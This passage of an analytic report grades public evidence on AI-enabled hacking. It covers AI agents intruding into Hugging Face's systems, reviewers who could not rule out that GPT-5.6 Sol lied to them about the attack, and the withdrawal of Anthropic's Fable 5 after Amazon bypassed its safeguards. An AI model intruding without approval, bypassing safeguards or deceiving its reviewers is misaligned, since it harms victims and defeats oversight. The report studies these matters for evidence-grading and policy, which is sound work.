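A victim's statement about its own systems gets a B when it admits damage. A statement that the damage was small benefits the victim, so it should get a C at most until someone else has seen the records. Hugging Face's confirmation that agents got in is therefore a B. Its statement on 16 July that it had found no tampering with public models is a D, because the company published neither its method nor the records it had searched.

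Hiring a reviewer doesn't by itself raise a claim from a C to a B. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but the introduction to its technical report doesn't list those findings. The claim that agents ran code on 41 servers stays a C until CrowdStrike or Hugging Face confirms that figure.

The review by METR and Redwood Research is on the border between B and A. Wijk and colleagues got nearly all their evidence from OpenAI, so their findings are B, but they checked whether OpenAI had given them a fair selection. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. This check makes their B much stronger than that of a reviewer who accepts whatever the client sends.

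Other features of the review would count against an A even if the records had come from elsewhere. OpenAI could redact the published version, and critics argued that this alone meant the review should not be called independent. The three reviewers also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The review's B also doesn't cover the number of servers, which the reviewers did not check.

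The evidence for the intrusion itself falls short of an A. Hugging Face and OpenAI held separate records that matched, which is better evidence than one victim's word, but both companies had reputations to protect, and OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, and investigators could raise the grade to an A by publishing findings from evidence they collected themselves.

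### Objections to grading

**Readers may take a low level to mean low danger.** A confirmed flaw in software on a billion devices (level 2) ranks below an intruder viewing one small company's staff calendar (level 3). Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with near-accidents. Printing the code with the line about what could have happened directly after it should help, as should avoiding traffic-light colours, but some readers will still look only at the number. Averaging the levels is also meaningless, though people will be tempted to do it. A forecast (0) and a theft (4) average to 2, the level for a flaw that nobody has used.

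**Secrecy can keep true claims at D.** The most serious objection is that a developer that responsibly hides an unpatched flaw gets the same grade as one that made the flaw up. A D means only that outsiders can't check the claim. The developer can move from D straight to B, without revealing dangerous details, by showing the records to a trusted reviewer who then confirms the claim in public. This works less well for small research groups, who may not find a reviewer willing to spend a week on their records.

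Secrecy also affects some claims more than others. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous ability, while researchers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold may keep most of the harmful details private. If developers follow both pieces of advice, reassuring claims will tend to have better public grades than alarming ones, even when the private evidence for both is equally good. Someone who compares the grades without knowing this will underestimate the danger of AI hacking.

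The history of the Admiralty Code suggests that graders will disagree, especially when a claim rates high on outcome and low on evidence, or the reverse. Two people should grade each claim without seeing each other's answers, and print both codes if they still disagree after discussing it. "3B or 3C, depending on whether the hired reviewer saw the original logs" is more useful than a single code that hides the dispute.

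**Claimants will write their reports to get better grades.** Some of this would be welcome, such as a company publishing its method just to get a C. The B is easier to abuse, because a company could show a friendly reviewer only the records that support its claim. Graders should therefore give a B for a reviewer's confirmation only if the reviewer chose the records or tested the selection, as Wijk and colleagues did with their random messages. A company could also fill a report with trivial claims that are easy to confirm, then advertise that 90% of them got a B or better. The scheme gives no overall grade, so readers should ignore any that a company advertises.

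### What a trial would have to show

Grading systems often rest more on argument than on experiment. In *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, Schünemann, Fretheim and Oxman (2006) advised the World Health Organization on grading evidence. They did not conduct a full systematic review, and relied partly on what other organisations did and on "logical arguments". That was reasonable for advice, but a new scheme with known weaknesses needs a trial before anyone relies on it.

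*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three ways intelligence agencies judge their own analysis: whether it met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds none of them perfect. A trial of the grading scheme could adapt all three, using graders who have no ties to the companies involved.

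The graders would first have to agree with one another more often than chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each give a C to 80% of claims and a B to the other 20%. If they assigned those grades at random, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the claims. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is only 0.25. They would need to agree on about 87% to reach 0.6, a reasonable minimum for both scales. The trial should include many mismatched claims, such as 4D and 1A, because a set in which serious outcomes always come with good evidence would make grading look too easy.

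Graders can agree because they have all made the same mistake, so some of the cases should be invented incidents for which the organisers know the right answer. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes a precedent, a research programme on a US standard for judging intelligence reports. The programme starts with problems that include all the information needed to solve them, so the researchers can compare each answer with a correct one.

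Real cases can test whether the letters predict which claims turn out to be wrong. Graders would read old reports as first published, and the organisers would then count how many claims in each grade were later found to be wrong. If 20% of the D claims and 5% of the B claims were wrong, a trial would need about 75 of each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It should count only claims that someone has since been able to check. Otherwise D claims would look too reliable, because nobody can correct a claim that has no details.

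In the last test, one group of readers would get an ordinary article about an intrusion, and another would get the same article with the codes and the two lines of text. Both groups would then answer questions about what the attackers reached, what harm is known, and what they themselves would do next if they ran a similar network. The codes would fail if the second group were no better at separating possible harm from actual harm, or if they said they would put off fixing a dangerous flaw because it was "only level 2". If the graders agreed on the outcome levels but not on the evidence grades, the levels would still be worth using, with a sentence about the evidence in place of the letter.

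## Using graded claims in forecasts and policy

Forecasters and officials want to know what AI hacking will do next, but even a highly graded test result gives them only part of the answer.

### What one test result changes

To estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack, a forecaster can multiply four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

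The numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 attackers who each make 12 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million:

100 × 12 × 0.02 × $1 million = $24 million a year

If a test of a new AI model justifies doubling the success rate to 4%, the estimate rises to $48 million. The test gives no information about how many people will attack, how often they will try or how much each victim will lose. Someone who doubled all four factors because of that one test would get $384 million.

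The other factors may well change too. Cheap agents could let each attacker try more often, and publicity could attract new attackers, but a forecaster needs separate evidence for each change. Deciding whether to double the success rate also takes judgement, since a model that does twice as well on an undefended practice network won't necessarily succeed twice as often against real companies.

If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about nine. The range around $24 million would then run from about $2.7 million to $216 million.

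### From benchmark scores to dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of this kind for nine types of attack. For one type of ransomware attack on small companies, carried out without help from AI, it multiplies 10 criminal groups by 200 attempts a year each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million per success, to get roughly $102 million a year.

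Much of this is informed guesswork. The estimate of 10 groups starts with about 700 criminals and gangs who use other people's ransomware, then rests on four assumptions: 200 of these were skilled groups of about ten people, 40% of those groups targeted companies of the right size, 40% of those both stole and locked files, and 29% of those got in through a software flaw. No test of an AI could confirm or refute any of these figures.

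The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, including getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining administrator privileges (70%). If nothing else changed, an AI that got in every time would raise the overall chance only to 10.7% and the yearly estimate to about $170 million. So a dramatic result on one step can have a modest effect on the total.

To add AI to the estimate, Murray and colleagues used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking-contest tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They asked nine security experts to imagine an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that AI. The experts did this only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the parts of five experts.

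Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. For example, the researchers tied ransom size to Cybench scores, while noting that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

These are the yearly totals for ransomware against small companies, according to the simulated experts:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
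| The best as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| One that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI of October 2025, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected AI to cause much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In the table, the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided range, while the $102 million estimated without AI comes from multiplying best guesses. Because the two were calculated differently, their similarity doesn't mean that AI added nothing.

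Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers could use the AI fully, without safeguards, and did not model defenders' responses in detail. In two of the nine types of attack, expected harm fell when attackers had 2025 AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Their numbers are more useful for locating disagreements. A critic who thinks 200 attempts a year is far too many can replace that number and see how much the result changes.

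Many AI developers use test results more simply, by setting thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared these thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) and found that many depend only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. The company Magic set one of the more measurable thresholds, which is reached when AI cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days by at least a factor of ten. Even this threshold covers only cost, so someone would still have to estimate how many more attacks the lower cost would lead to.

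Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which each one depends on those that feed into it. Murray and colleagues also used one. Some of the probabilities come from benchmark scores and expert testing, and others come from evidence about attackers and victims, so new evidence about any of them updates the estimate. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing and do not propose a single threshold.

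A network like this can also hide weak evidence. In their introduction, Jackson and colleagues state as fact that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. That figure comes from Anthropic, which did not explain it, and it gets only a D for evidence. A forecaster who entered it as a measurement would get an estimate that looked much more certain than it was. A better method would give each input a range, with wider ranges for lower-graded claims.

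### What time horizons measure

Forecasters often use the "time horizons" published by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

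A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. METR's tasks have no victims, and it didn't count attacks or damage, so the trend alone doesn't support a forecast of ten times as many attacks or ten times the damage. A model with a longer time horizon may make no difference to an attacker whose usual break-in takes an hour. The trend could justify forecasting a higher success rate for long, many-step attacks, once someone has confirmed that progress on software tasks carries over to hacking.

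Forecasting the number of attacks requires counts from several periods, all made using the same method. The UK notice of November 2026 reported a "marked rise" but included no such counts.

### Writing a forecast question

A forecast can be scored only if people agree afterwards on whether the event happened. "Will AI cause a major cyberattack in 2027?" fails this test, because forecasters could argue for years over "cause" and "major". A better version names an outcome level, the evidence required and the sources that settle it:

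"Will an organisation lose at least $10 million in a single intrusion that begins in 2027 and in which an AI agent runs commands on the organisation's systems without a person approving each one?"

- **Outcome:** level 4 (measured harm), with a published figure for the loss.
- **Evidence:** grade B or better for both the loss and the AI's part.
- **Sources:** a statement or financial filing by the victim, or a report by CISA, the FBI or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.
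- **Deadline:** the source must appear by 31 March 2028.
- **Unknowns:** if no listed source establishes the AI's part by then, the answer is "no".

It helps to try a question on past cases before publishing it. If this question's dates were moved back a year, neither of the best-known intrusions of 2026 would count. The loss at Binance was far above $10 million, but its account of the intrusion doesn't establish that an AI agent acted without approval. At Hugging Face, agents clearly acted without approval, but nobody has published the cost. A forecaster who wants to include events like the Hugging Face intrusion should ask a second question at level 3, which needs no figure for the loss.

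The answer to such a question also depends on disclosure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack that fits the description and, if it happens, a 30% chance that a listed source will confirm all the details in time. The forecast should be 15%. The forecaster should publish both the 15% and the 50%, because a reader who took 15% as the chance of the attack would underestimate it by more than a factor of three.

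### Acting on potential alone

Some people argue that governments have to act on what AI has done in tests, because proof of harm comes too late to prevent it. Defenders may need months to repair their systems, and a government can't undo the help a model has already given attackers. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* applies this argument to Anthropic's Fable 5. If users could easily get past its safeguards, the model could pose foreseeable national security risks large enough that a government might intervene if another technology posed them.

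The argument against acting on weak claims is that they are easy to make. If officials act on them, companies that benefit will make more of them, and money will go to the wrong defences. A company could also use an alarming report to get a rival's product taken off the market.

Both arguments are sound, and a policy can respect both, because evidence that an AI can hack can be strong long before anyone has been hurt. An official can refuse to act on a badly supported test result without waiting for someone to be harmed before acting on a well-supported one. The US government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how hard it is to do this quickly.

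### The evidence for withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, but made only Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, available to the public. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how it had bypassed the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

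On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials and news reports gave several reasons for the order, with very different support:

| Claim | Code | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
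| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard on Fable 5 | 1B | Anthropic reviewed the report and confirmed it |
| The bypass gave users hacking ability they could not get elsewhere | 1D | No published test supports it; Anthropic denies it |
| Foreign military intelligence services could use the models | 0D | The Commerce Department's letter asserts the risk |
| A China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos 5 | 3D | One unnamed source |

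The concern that models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence comes from the order itself, which Reuters saw and described in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). The claim about a China-linked group comes from a Semafor story, which *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) repeated with the caution "if confirmed".

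The decision should have depended heavily on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and the eight other models Anthropic tested could all do the same. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected very little. In the invented example above, removing a model that doubles the success rate saves $24 million a year if attackers have no substitute. If another model gives them 90% of the improvement, the saving falls to $2.4 million.

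Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its post names the models but doesn't include the prompts or outputs needed to repeat the comparison. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from the day of the order, described only a few minor, already known flaws and didn't mention the exploit code. Press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described a more serious concern, that the bypass made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working exploits.

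Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Her comments support Anthropic's account of what the report contained, but she did not say that other models could do the same.

The government has defended the order without publishing its analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have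 reached that view only after the order was issued.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the executive refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not provide any details of the threat.

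Senator Mark Warner's more alarming claim was also circulating that month. He said the head of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to an unnamed US official cited by Defense One (2026), Warner had misunderstood, and the work was part of an authorised security test. There is no public evidence that the claim influenced the order, but a policymaker who heard only Warner's version would have thought a real break-in had occurred.

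The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

The evidence for the order went beyond the jailbreak report. Tests had already shown that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, so the safety of the public version depended on its filters. The lawyers at Mayer Brown, who criticize the order's legal basis, accept that the public record supports some risk of foreign military use. But this evidence was a much stronger reason to check the filters urgently than to cut off every foreign user, including those in allied countries. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision because it was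 made without formal testing or an agreed threshold, and that criticism is fair on the public evidence.

The episode also changed the incentives for making claims. An official told Axios that other models did not worry the administration because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A developer that advertises its model as uniquely dangerous may gain publicity, but it now also risks a government order. Developers and researchers also have a new reason not to disclose small jailbreaks, and their silence would leave the government with less evidence next time.

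### Matching the decision to the evidence

A simple rule connects the strength of a claim to the steps it can justify. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *H* the harm that a step would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the step. The step is worth taking if

*p* × *H* > *C*

If a step would prevent $24 million of harm and costs $100,000, it is worth taking even if the claim has only a 0.5% chance of being true. If it costs $12 million, the claim has to be more likely true than false. Letter grades aren't probabilities, so someone still has to estimate *p*, but the rule explains why cheap steps need less evidence than expensive ones. These are reasonable minimums:

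| Decision | Cost if the claim is wrong | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search logs for a listed address, or install an existing fix | Hours of staff time | D is enough if the claim names the address or the software |
| Give defenders early access to a model, or ask its developer for records | Small and easy to reverse | A test result graded C |
| Require a new filter, or limit a release for a few weeks | Lost sales and blocked defensive work | A test result graded B, and a comparison with models that people can already use |
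| Set insurance prices or a yearly security budget | A year of badly spent money | Counts of intrusions and losses graded B, with the counting method |
| Ban a model or a type of model | Large and hard to reverse | A test result graded A, the same comparison, and an estimate of harm with its assumptions |

Of these decisions, only the one about prices and budgets requires proof that someone has been hurt. The June order was formally temporary, but its immediate effect was close to a ban, and the public evidence met only part of the standard for a limited release. Anthropic had confirmed the bypass, but no government tester had published a comparison with other models.

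Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The score for added ability would supply the missing comparison with existing tools, as long as someone other than the developer assigns it.

Emergencies are the hardest case because a government may have to act before anyone can run a proper test. An emergency order could expire after two weeks unless the agency publishes evidence that meets the standard for a longer order. If the evidence is secret, the agency could show it to a court or a congressional committee, which would state publicly whether the evidence supports the order. There is little sign of such a rule so far. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*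 reports that the administration finalised a framework for releasing advanced models in early August but declined to make it public, so developers and voters can't check what evidence the next order would need.
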